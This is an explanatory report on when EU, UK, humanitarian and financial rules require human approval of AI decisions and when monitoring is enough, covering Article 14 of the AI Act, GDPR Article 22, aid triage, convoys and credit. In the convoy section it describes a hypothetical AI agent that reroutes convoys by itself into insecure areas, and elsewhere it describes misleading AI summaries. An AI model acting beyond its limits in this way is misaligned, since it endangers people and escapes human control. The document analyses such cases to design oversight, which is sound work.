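Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, policing and public benefits. A tool that scores households for cash aid is on the list if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. A charity that distributes its own money may fall outside that entry, even though the families face the same risk.

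A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for somebody else's assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, human involvement does not affect classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. This supports grading a use as if nobody were reviewing it.

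The Act divides oversight between the provider, who builds the system or has it built, and the deployer, who uses it. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. An organisation can become a provider without intending to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the examples of using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose and building an agent to sift CVs. An aid office that adapted a general chatbot to assess benefit claims for a ministry might therefore have to supply the oversight controls itself.

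The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
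- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each output. A person who can follow the system, override it and stop it has all five abilities, even if most outputs take effect before anyone reads them. The list also includes the power to reverse an output, which suggests that some outputs will already have taken effect. The strongest evidence is a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera. Two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The article imposes this rule "in addition" to its other requirements, which would be odd if they already required a person to approve each output.

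Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so monitoring is not acceptable for every high-risk system. If a wrong output does permanent harm within a minute and a monitor needs five minutes to notice it, a stop button is hardly effective oversight. The organisation would then need human approval before the system acts, firm limits on what the system may do, or a different system.

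### When the AI Act's duties begin

Organisations have had to comply with Article 22 since 2018, but Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

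| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a change |

The exemption for older systems depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market, so a supplier can keep selling an unchanged design to new customers under it. A private company could buy a recruitment system in 2029 that lawfully lacks the controls in Article 14, so it should ask the supplier about them. The EU moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028.

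Official guidance on interpreting Article 14 is still scarce. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out in May, three months after the legal deadline. They explain which systems are high-risk, but not how to oversee them. In September, the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still called them a draft. The amended Act requires further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and on the duties of deployers.

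Technical standards should eventually give more detail. Once the EU has published the reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standard on human oversight is to be EN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. According to Data Protection Report, by May 2026 three other drafts, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, had gone out for public enquiry, while most of the standards were still in preparation. EN 18229-1 was still unfinished at that point, so any supplier advertising compliance with it would have been referring to an incomplete text.

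### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human involvement counts under Article 22 of the GDPR only if it is meaningful, though the article does not use that word. A token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, has since set a stricter standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. A caseworker with full authority to change refusals could still fail this test if their changes introduced as many errors as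 they removed. An organisation can detect this only by comparing results over many cases.

The same paper recommends a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the deployer should treat the system as if it operated by itself. Police in Durham, England, introduced such a system in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The presumption is not binding, because the EDPS disclaims any legal interpretation. But it resembles the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, and an organisation that adopted it would be less likely to assume that a formal signature is enough to comply with the law.

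The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns these ideas into questions an organisation can answer about its own arrangements. It includes the following signs of real involvement.

| What reviewers need | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Authority | Their task description explicitly lets them override the system, and they can halt it without fear of reprisal |
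| Time | Each shift has a maximum workload, and they do no other tasks while reviewing |
| Understanding | They know the subject, see the reasons for each output, and have had training on the system's limits and on automation bias |
| Independent judgement | The organisation periodically tests their decisions without the system's help and rotates them between tasks |
| A record | The organisation logs and analyses every override and audits a sample of decisions |

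The checklist also recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals' rights. It was written for EU institutions, though DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends it to companies as well. The EDPS warns that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance. An organisation could tick every box and still breach Article 22 if its caseworkers in practice accepted whatever the system proposed.

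One of the measures is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. Neither a low nor a high rate is reassuring by itself. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is really reviewing, but the EDPS considers a system unfit for use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. The organisation therefore has to find out whether the reviewers were right.

The Dutch data protection authority, which consulted on its own guidance in 2025, groups similar questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The grouping is useful because most causes of token review lie outside the reviewer. For example, a conscientious caseworker cannot consider all the relevant data if the screen shows only a score and a green button.

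### The more permissive British rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. These apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

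Under the new articles, an organisation no longer needs one of three narrow exceptions before it lets a system make significant decisions about people. It can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its legitimate interests. In return, it must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British company may therefore choose monitoring for many decisions that would need human approval in the EU.

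The old approach still applies to special category data, which includes data on health, ethnicity and religion. A significant decision that is solely automated may use such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. An aid organisation that takes account of disability or pregnancy when it scores people for cash aid is using health data, so the stricter rule applies even if those facts carry little weight in the score.

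British law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) contains the same definition for police and other law enforcement bodies. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

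Chambers' legal commentary *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* concludes that a person must be actively and genuinely involved, must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change the outcome. A veto window lets a reviewer stop an output before it goes out, but a reviewer who never opened the file was not actively involved. As in the EU, it seems safest to treat any case that nobody examined as solely automated.

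The most detailed British guidance is the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), issued as a consultation draft on 31 March. It will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Organisations should check whether a final version has replaced the draft. The ICO's shorter guidance, *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, needs careful reading because it describes solely automated decisions as ones made "without any human involvement". This could suggest that having any reviewer, however passive, exempts a decision from the rules, but the statute and the longer guidance both require the involvement to be meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which suggests that such misunderstandings are common.

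### Whether good monitoring protects better than formal approval

Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring monitoring, and think the natural reading of Article 22 requires approval. They argue that well-run monitoring may protect people better than approval. Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions but doesn't state what a person must contribute, so a caseworker who clicks "approve" on every refusal an AI tool recommends could satisfy its literal wording without protecting anyone. An attentive monitor might notice that the tool had begun to refuse every family from one district.

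This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it compares good monitoring with bad approval. A caseworker who properly examines each refusal can correct it before the family receives it, while an attentive monitor can do so only for the refusals they reach in time. Baum and Laux make a conceptual case, and evidence on how reviewers behave is needed to show how often approval is as empty as they fear. Their criticism also has less force against Article 22 as courts and regulators now interpret it. After *SCHUFA*, and given the guidelines on meaningful involvement, an organisation whose reviewers approved decisions without examining them would be taking a considerable legal risk.

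Article 14 is better described as setting a standard of effectiveness, which an organisation can meet with monitoring, approval or both, so their account of it as a demand for monitoring is slightly too narrow. The article treats the two-person check of biometric matches as an oversight measure, and the deployer may not act on a match without that check. It also mentions systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, where a person is usually in the loop already.

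Even if Baum and Laux are right about protection, an organisation cannot substitute good monitoring for the human involvement that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. The AI Act, as amended in 2026, expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected. If an organisation's tool refuses cash by itself and no exception applies, the organisation breaches Article 22 however skilled its monitors are. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, human approval will not be enough either if the system is high-risk and the approvers cannot understand its output or stop it. A high-risk system that makes significant decisions about people will often need both a caseworker who decides each case and someone else who monitors the overall pattern.

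### Which rules forbid monitoring alone

The table lists only laws. Its verdicts on monitoring are inferences from the laws' wording, since the laws do not use "monitoring" in this sense.

| Situation | Is monitoring alone enough? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision about a person in the EU, with no exception | No | GDPR Article 22, in force |
| The same, but necessary for a contract or with explicit consent | Yes, if the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | GDPR Article 22, in force |
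| The same, but authorised by EU or national law | Yes, with the safeguards in that law | GDPR Article 22, in force |
| Significant decision about a person in the UK, without special category data | Yes, with the four safeguards | UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D, in force |
| The same, with special category data | No, unless one of the strict conditions applies | UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D, in force |
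| High-risk AI system in general | Yes, if the oversight is effective | AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Acting on a remote biometric match | No, with some exceptions for policing, migration and borders | AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 |
| Police decision with adverse legal effects, based only on a later biometric search | No | AI Act Article 26, from December 2027 |
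| Output with no significant effect on a person, from a system that is not high-risk | These laws do not regulate the choice | None of the three |

If a use falls under several rows, the strictest one determines the review. The exceptions in the second and third rows are still subject to EU limits on sensitive data. Where these general laws leave the choice open, sector rules may still require approval, as some finance rules do.

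The aid organisation's internal summaries and its ranking of districts would normally belong in the last row. Its cash programme belongs in the first row if it operates in the EU and no law authorises automated decisions. Article 22 covers favourable decisions too if their effects are significant, so it would still apply to the grants if the tool approved aid automatically and held only the refusals for a caseworker. That arrangement would spare most families a wait, but a family given half the cash it needs would also have received an automated decision that no caseworker had looked at.

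## Humanitarian, protection and security uses that need approval first

Aid organisations often work in places with no law on AI, where no rule like Article 22 of the GDPR specifies when a person must decide. Yet AI already determines who receives aid, who is flagged and who is excluded, according to *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* by McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve. Much of the available guidance comes from SAFE AI, the voluntary framework with three risk tiers, and from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects and assists people in armed conflicts.

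Monitoring alone is a poor choice when an AI system decides who gets aid, ranks protection cases, advises people in distress, releases information that could locate someone, or routes convoys. In all of these uses, an error can do permanent harm before a monitor sees any sign of it. The SAFE AI examples illustrate how such errors could happen, but they aren't records of real incidents, so they don't show how often the errors occur.

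### Deciding who gets aid

If a system wrongly leaves a family off a cash list, they go without the money from the day of the distribution. The organisation can pay them later, but that does not undo the meals they skipped or return the goat they sold to buy food.

A monitor can't easily notice the mistake, because the family's name is missing. Staff at the distribution see only the people who came. McElhinney and colleagues describe outputs that quietly drop people from lists while nobody checks the source, because the system seems to be working. They warn that AI can exclude people across several agencies at once, faster than any existing feedback loop can detect.

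Approval helps only if the approver has information the system lacks. McElhinney and colleagues give the example of a tool that estimates need partly from employment and reported mobility. It has no variable for the costs of a disability or for reliance on others for daily care, so it underestimates the needs of disabled people who have jobs. A caseworker who sees only a low score and the word "employed" would probably approve the refusal, but one who has talked to the household might know that most of the wage pays for a carer. Someone also has to compare the tool's results across groups.

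The harm arrives even faster when software checks identity at the distribution point. *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict* (Lewis and Wiheba, 2026), a Harvard Law School framework for governments, describes a hypothetical facial-recognition system that compares each person with a database of registered recipients. It returns a match, a non-match or an uncertainty flag for an official to review. Someone it fails to recognise could leave without relief a minute later. Lewis and Wiheba want officials to establish whether the result would only trigger a further check or would in practice decide who gets relief.

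A sensible arrangement would release aid as soon as a face scan matches, and require an official to confirm any refusal after giving the person another way to prove who they are. But the official's review would not reduce the risk that somebody later uses the scans for surveillance or detention, which is a reason to consider not collecting them.

McElhinney and colleagues also tell organisations not to proceed if a system would significantly affect people who cannot opt out, unless the organisation can fix this. Few hungry families can opt out if the only other option is no aid. *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024), an ICRC adviser's account of its AI policy, describes a remedy: the organisation should offer an effective and accessible alternative to people who cannot or do not want to rely on AI.

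### Ranking protection cases

In humanitarian work, protection means keeping people safe from violence, abuse and exploitation. Errors in ranking protection cases are harder to see than wrongful refusals, because nobody is refused. McElhinney and colleagues describe a tool that ranks cases by estimated severity. Because of a gap in its data, it systematically gives low scores to cases involving women with limited mobility, who then get lower-priority follow-up despite acute need.

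The ranking error takes effect as soon as caseworkers start at the top of the list. A woman in danger that night may be assaulted before anyone opens her file, and no later correction can undo that. A monitor would see nothing unusual, because the highest-ranked cases get their visits as usual and hers is one unread file among many. She is also less able than most people to go to the office and ask why nobody has come.

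McElhinney and colleagues put this example in Tier 2, where they mainly advise monitoring. They even list caseworkers' reliance on a triage score among their Tier 1 examples, where they advise only raising awareness of cognitive shortcuts and asking the model for its reasoning. Their rule on the consequences of error is a better guide. It calls for an expert's evaluation here, because a wrong score could leave someone exposed to violence.

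A caseworker should read each case before a low rank delays it, because the harm comes from letting a case wait. Approving only the finished list would achieve little, since a list of scores looks much the same whether or not one of them is wrong. If the team cannot read every case on the day it arrives, the tool may move apparently urgent ones forward. This delays the others, so the team also needs a limit on how long any case can go unread.

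Summaries need similar treatment. In another SAFE AI example, a confidently worded summary of protection data misrepresents how serious an emerging pattern is, and staff escalate it too late. A tool can safely raise an alarm without approval, because a false alarm takes only some staff time. But a person who has read the underlying reports should confirm any conclusion that no escalation is needed.

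### Advice to people in distress

A chatbot's advice takes effect when somebody reads it. McElhinney and colleagues give the example of a psychosocial support system that generates inappropriate advice, which a vulnerable person acts on with serious consequences. A monitor following the conversation live would see the reply when the user did, and stopping the chatbot would not withdraw that reply. A monitor who read the transcript the next morning could send a correction, but by then the person might have acted on the advice or stopped using the service.

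For mental health advice and other high-risk topics, McElhinney and colleagues recommend refusing to use generated content and providing an alternative without AI. This is stricter than requiring approval. There is a case for a less strict rule, because a trained counsellor who edits suggested replies might help more people than one who types every word. The general Tier 3 rule, which treats AI output as a recommendation to a human expert, seems to allow this. However, a counsellor with six conversations open would be tempted to send whatever draft appeared, so the organisation would have to limit the number of conversations per counsellor. Refusal seems right for a chatbot that replies by itself.

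People may raise a topic even if a chatbot refuses to discuss it. Someone may ask when the office opens and add that they cannot go on. Even a chatbot that answers only questions about office hours therefore needs a way to pass a conversation to a person. It should do this without waiting for approval, because an unnecessary transfer takes only a few minutes of a counsellor's time. If no counsellor is on duty at night, the safest reply is probably a fixed text that an expert has checked, with a telephone number that somebody answers.

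### Information that could locate someone

Correct information about a person's location can be dangerous. Suppose a man asks an aid organisation's chatbot whether his wife has registered at a camp. If she has fled from him, an accurate answer puts her at risk, and a monitor who checks replies for mistakes will find nothing wrong. Nobody can take the answer back once he has read it, and the organisation may never learn what he did next.

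A person should approve any release of information that could be used to locate someone, after checking who wants it and why. This is an inference from the kind of harm involved. McElhinney and colleagues do not state this rule in those words, but they tell teams to assess whether outputs could help somebody identify or target individuals. The same check should apply to published reports, because a village, an age and an injury may together identify a person the report does not name.

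The approval also has to come before data leave the organisation. In one SAFE AI example, a staff member writes a report on the protection situation with a free AI drafting tool and accidentally includes enough detail for someone to re-identify and locate community members. The tool's terms let the vendor store whatever users enter. The data leave the organisation before the tool produces a draft, so a manager's approval of the finished report comes too late to prevent the leak. A control on what staff enter would help, such as a ban on putting case data into outside tools.

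In another example, a hostile party exploits an eligibility system to find people seeking protection. Neither kind of review helps much against this, and the organisation would do better to hold less data and secure it properly.

Searches inside a secure system need less caution. *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI* (Staehelin, 2025), a speech by the head of the ICRC's East Asia delegation, described visual recognition software that identifies missing civilians and combatants from photographs of documents, military tags and written reports. A suggested match does no harm while it stays with the tracing staff, but a person should confirm it before they contact the family. A family wrongly told that a son is dead will suffer even if someone corrects the mistake the next day.

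### Convoy routes and staff security

Good figures can mislead someone who is monitoring convoys. McElhinney and colleagues imagine an AI agent that reallocates routes by itself to "maximize delivery efficiency" and unexpectedly sends convoys through insecure areas. A dashboard could show shorter journeys and more deliveries. The monitor can turn a lorry round, but may not realise that anything is wrong until a convoy is attacked.

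Less dangerous routing errors can also go unnoticed. In another of their examples, a faulty map update causes a tool to plan longer journeys for field visits. Staff reach fewer households and discover the cause only weeks later.

McElhinney and colleagues are unusually firm about security. They restrict AI to an advisory role in all sensitive and security-related decisions, require a human expert to approve critical ones, and want hard limits on what an agent may decide. Under these rules, the agent could propose a new route, but the drivers would keep to the old one until a security expert approved the change.

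The approver needs evidence that the agent did not use. A logistics officer who sees the same travel times as the agent will probably agree with it. AI can also affect the approver's other information. In another example, a staff member shares an AI summary of a situation report for a discussion about movement planning. The summary omits a key development, which a colleague notices only by checking the original. A security officer who relied on such a summary could approve a dangerous route. Calling a local partner or the last driver who used the road would be a better check.

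Some of the work does not need approval. Staehelin mentioned tests of AI to optimise aid delivery routes. Software can reasonably choose the loading order, departure times and stops within a corridor that a security officer has approved for the day. Alarms should also go out automatically. If a tool detects shelling near a road, drivers need the warning before an officer confirms it. The drivers should decide for themselves whether to stop, since an open road may be the worst place to wait.

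### How the ICRC and Harvard approaches differ

Both the ICRC and the Harvard researchers approach the problem less prescriptively than SAFE AI does.

The ICRC's 2024 AI policy guides its own staff. Devidal describes it as a precautionary policy under which the ICRC should use AI only where it makes a tangible positive difference and effective safeguards are in place before deployment. He considers that administrative uses can be low-risk, but that uses affecting programmes or contact with affected people can have deep consequences for those people's lives. Staehelin takes a stronger position, saying that humans "must always remain in control" of decisions that affect people's lives, rights and dignity.

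Control is a looser requirement than approval, and someone who only monitors the system and can halt it could claim to control a cash list. But Staehelin also said that AI cannot replace human judgement, and if nobody reads the decision to refuse a family aid, no human has judged their case. His principle therefore supports requiring human approval for refusals of aid and other decisions about individuals, although this is an inference and Devidal calls the policy aspirational.

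Devidal writes that the ICRC should also avoid AI that erodes its ability to be physically present and interact directly with people. Neither kind of review addresses this concern, because a caseworker could carefully approve every message and still never meet the family.

Lewis and Wiheba avoid categorical answers. They write for governments, which have duties under international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), such as those concerning the rapid and unimpeded passage of relief. They suggest that officials work through five questions:

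- Which legal obligations and humanitarian objectives are at issue?
- Which cognitive tasks, such as assessing civilian need, do those obligations require?
- What role would AI play in those tasks?
- Would relying on AI support, alter or undermine the humanitarian purpose?
- Could a legally responsible person still exercise enough "cognitive agency"?

Cognitive agency means that the person knows what the obligation is, intends in good faith to carry it out, and does the thinking it requires. In one relief example, a liaison officer uses a model that forecasts food insecurity, predicts population movements and identifies delivery routes. Much depends on whether the officer treats its outputs as background information, as recommendations to follow unless there is a reason not to, or as decisive.

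An official who signs without thinking would meet a simple approval requirement but fail this test. The test is less useful to a field coordinator who has to decide quickly whether relief lorries leave. An organisation could adopt SAFE AI's firm rules as its default and use the Harvard questions to examine proposed exceptions, ideally before an emergency begins. For example, a government that wanted a model to close relief routes automatically would have to explain how the responsible officer could still judge whether a closure obstructs relief.

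### The use of force

Armed forces face the same choice over decisions to kill. Neither the Pentagon's 2023 directive on "appropriate" human judgement nor its 2026 targeting doctrine sets a general rule that a human must approve every strike.

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* calls it essential to preserve human control and judgement in decisions with serious consequences for people's lives, especially where those decisions pose risks to life and are governed by humanitarian law. The ICRC has also called for clear rules to restrict or prohibit autonomous weapons. Staehelin warned that even systems that only support targeting can speed up decisions beyond human cognitive capacity. A person may then approve each strike without time to judge it.

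Over-reliance on AI may have contributed to the deaths of about 120 children in 2026, when a strike hit a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, but the facts are in dispute. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the deaths at the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

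Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

These accounts could all be true. Somebody may have approved the strike based on old intelligence, using software that worked as designed. It is still unclear whether that approval was adequate, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds on average, does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams may have worked at once. Judging the approval would require knowing who gave it, what they saw and which warnings reached them.

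### When approval would delay aid

One objection to requiring approval is that people in an emergency cannot wait. After an earthquake, a rough payment today may do more good than an accurate one in three weeks. McElhinney and colleagues partly accept this objection. They describe SAFE AI as particularly suited to crises where operations are already running, and as an aid to planning for sudden crises.

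Requiring approval does not have to delay everything, because an organisation can decide in advance what happens if nobody approves or rejects a request. It should choose the less harmful outcome, which means not disclosing a person's location and usually means paying out cash. A convoy should normally stay where it is, although people at its destination may go hungry while it waits.

The simplest way to avoid delay is to pay every household in the affected area the same default sum first, without using a system to score anyone. Some households that could have managed without the money will receive it, but none has to wait for an assessment. The organisation can use scores later, with approval, to decide who needs more.

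If the organisation cannot afford that, it can require approval for refusals only. Suppose 10,000 households apply, and ten caseworkers can each examine 40 files a day. Examining every file would take 25 working days. If the tool pays the 9,000 households it accepts and holds the other 1,000 for review, the caseworkers can finish in two and a half days, but nobody checks the 9,000 payments before they go out.

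A reduced payment should count as a refusal, since half the money may leave a family without enough food. The organisation has to reserve funds for the held cases, or the automatic payments might exhaust the budget before a caseworker overturns a refusal. If no caseworker has read a case after three days, the household could receive the first payment anyway. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, automatic grants with significant effects still need a legal exception.

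Having a person approve each refusal does not help families who never applied or whose names never reached the tool, because they have no refusal to review. These families need a place to ask in person.

Sending every decision to a distant head office also causes delay. A caseworker on site could approve payments up to a fixed amount, and a security officer near the route could approve a corridor each morning, valid until the evening or the next incident. The readiness checklist by McElhinney and colleagues includes a question about who covers for the person accountable for AI decisions when that person is absent. Field operations need this cover at night and when the telephone network is down.

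Local caseworkers who are given authority to refuse grants may face threats if they live beside the families they refuse. They could approve grants themselves and pass proposed refusals to a colleague elsewhere. SAFE AI does not prescribe default payments, requiring approval only for refusals, or this kind of delegation, so an organisation that wants to rely on them should rehearse them before an emergency.

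### Which uses need approval and which parts staff may monitor

The ICRC's statements do not bind other organisations. "Inference" in the table means that the likely harm supports requiring approval, although the named source does not explicitly require it. The suggestions in the last column are also inferences, except for chatbots that answer questions about office hours, which SAFE AI allows.

| Use | Why monitoring alone fails | Source and its force | Parts that staff may monitor |
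|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or reducing aid | The family goes without before anyone notices, and its name may simply be missing | McElhinney and colleagues: strict human-in-the-loop review, voluntary. GDPR Article 22: law, where it applies | Full payments, where the law allows; flags for possible duplicates |
| Ranking protection cases | A case with a wrongly low rank looks like any other unread file | Inference from the cost-of-error rule of McElhinney and colleagues, which is voluntary | Moving urgent cases forward, with a limit on how long others go unread |
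| Advising people in distress | The person may act on the advice before anyone can correct it | McElhinney and colleagues: refuse generated advice on high-risk topics, voluntary | Answers about office hours; transfers to a counsellor |
| Releasing information that could locate someone | Nobody can recall the information, and a correct answer may be the harmful one | Inference from the examples of McElhinney and colleagues | Searches and suggested matches inside a secure system |
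| Routing convoys and moving staff | The figures may look good until an attack | McElhinney and colleagues: advisory use and expert sign-off, voluntary | Scheduling within an approved corridor; security alarms |
| Using force | Nobody can undo a death | ICRC: preserve human control and judgement, a policy position. US directive: "appropriate" human judgement, binding on US forces | Collecting and sorting information, if a person checks its age and source before any strike |

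## Finance and insurance uses that need approval first

A bank that suspects fraud can hold one payment, close the customer's account or report the customer to the authorities, and a single score may lead to any of these actions. An insurer's software may approve a claim for a cracked phone screen and deny one for a medical scan. A firm that chose one kind of review for all fraud or claims decisions would therefore choose the wrong kind for some of them.

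Software can reasonably hold a suspicious payment or pay a small claim while staff monitor the system. A person should approve any decision to refuse credit or cover, close an account, report a customer or deny a claim before it takes effect. Some places legally require this approval for some of these decisions. For the others, the recommendation is a judgement about the likely harm.

### Holding a payment

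An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, so a bank must stop it or let it go before an analyst could review it. If the payment is fraudulent, the recipient can move the money on within minutes and the bank may never recover it. If the bank stops a genuine payment, an analyst can usually correct the mistake the same day. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept monitoring for fraud detection for this kind of reason. The EU's AI Act leaves systems that detect financial fraud out of its high-risk entry on creditworthiness, so a bank may choose monitoring for them.

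A hold can still do serious harm if nobody reviews it. A buyer whose deposit arrives three days late may lose the house. The bank therefore needs enough analysts to clear the queue, a deadline for each case, and a phone line that connects customers to someone who can release the money. If the bank released payments automatically at the deadline, a fraudster could wait for the money, so overdue cases should go to a more senior analyst.

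Blocking a whole account is more serious than holding one payment, because it also stops the customer from paying rent and buying food. Software may have to impose the block if a thief is emptying the account, but a person should confirm it within hours or lift it.

### Closing an account and reporting a customer

Closing an account is seldom urgent. EU payment law normally requires a bank to give two months' notice, and the bank can hold suspicious payments in the meantime, so waiting a day for an analyst's approval does little harm. A wrongful closure can seriously harm the customer, and reopening the account later does not undo effects such as a missed rent payment. An employer may have nowhere to pay the customer's wages, and another bank may be wary of taking the customer on.

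A reviewer monitoring account closures would see a list of accounts with high fraud scores and have little reason to doubt any of them. An account that suddenly receives forty small transfers might belong to a fraud ring, or to a woman collecting money for her brother's funeral. An analyst who has to approve the closure can ask the account holder about the transfers before the account is closed.

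In the EU, this conclusion is partly law. Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions with effects this serious. From 10 July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also require "meaningful human intervention" when a firm uses automated processes under those rules to decide whether to take on or keep a customer. The regulation does not specify when the person must intervene, but the intervention is meant to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, which is hard to do after the firm has closed the account.

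A bank's report to the authorities about a customer needs approval for a different reason. The bank generally may not tell customers that it has reported them, so an innocent customer cannot object, and the bank cannot undo the disclosure. The new EU regulation lets customers challenge automated decisions but exempts these reports. An analyst's check before the report is sent is therefore the customer's main protection. Requiring that check for every report is a judgement call, and the bank needs enough analysts to report real crime promptly. Software can still raise the alerts and collect the transactions for the analyst to read.

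### Refusing credit

A lender that monitors its refusals cannot easily find out which ones were mistakes. Its accounts show a loss when a borrower doesn't repay, but they don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid, because those people never got the loan. The default rate could look excellent while the software turned away thousands of reliable borrowers, some of whom then borrowed elsewhere at a higher price.

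A loan officer who reviews a refusal before it goes out can look for facts missing from the score, such as a new job. This takes time, but the lender can make offers automatically within fixed limits and tell the remaining applicants that a person will decide the next day. Those limits matter to borrowers too, because an approval can harm someone who cannot afford the loan.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, read with the *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scores, lenders in the EU generally can't rely on monitoring alone when they refuse credit, unless they can show that an exception applies. The AI Act separately lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so lenders will need effective oversight of them from December 2027. That listing alone doesn't require a person to approve each decision.

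Singapore's new guidelines also leave the choice open. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. They set out what supervisors expect but are not a statute. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, uses with a high impact on customers, such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting, need closer scrutiny and stronger controls, while basic policies are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meetings.

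Firms have until 7 October 2027 to set up governance, an AI inventory and a way to assess AI risks, and until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on controls throughout a system's life, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules. The Business Times reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that human oversight is one of those controls, and firms are to apply it in proportion to risk. The regulator plans to consult again in 2027 on AI agents.

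During the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms in Asia, argued that oversight should be "anchored in context, use, and impact". That principle is compatible with requiring approval for credit refusals, since few uses have a greater impact on the applicant. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the November 2025 draft also expected firms to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue in their reviewers. A lender would fail to do so if it gave one officer 600 refusals to approve in a morning.

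### Pricing or refusing life and health cover

Insurers price most policies from a table, and if the table is sound, having a person approve each quotation adds little. An actuary should instead approve the table and its limits in advance, and staff can then monitor the quotations. Staff need to compare prices across groups of customers, because each quotation from an unfair table looks ordinary on its own.

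An underwriter should approve any refusal of life or health cover before the applicant receives it. Refusals often depend on a medical fact that software may misread, such as an old test result that a later one corrected. Application forms often ask whether another insurer has ever refused the applicant, so a wrong refusal can also hurt later applications to other insurers. Unusually high prices should need the same approval, because a premium the applicant could never pay is effectively a refusal.

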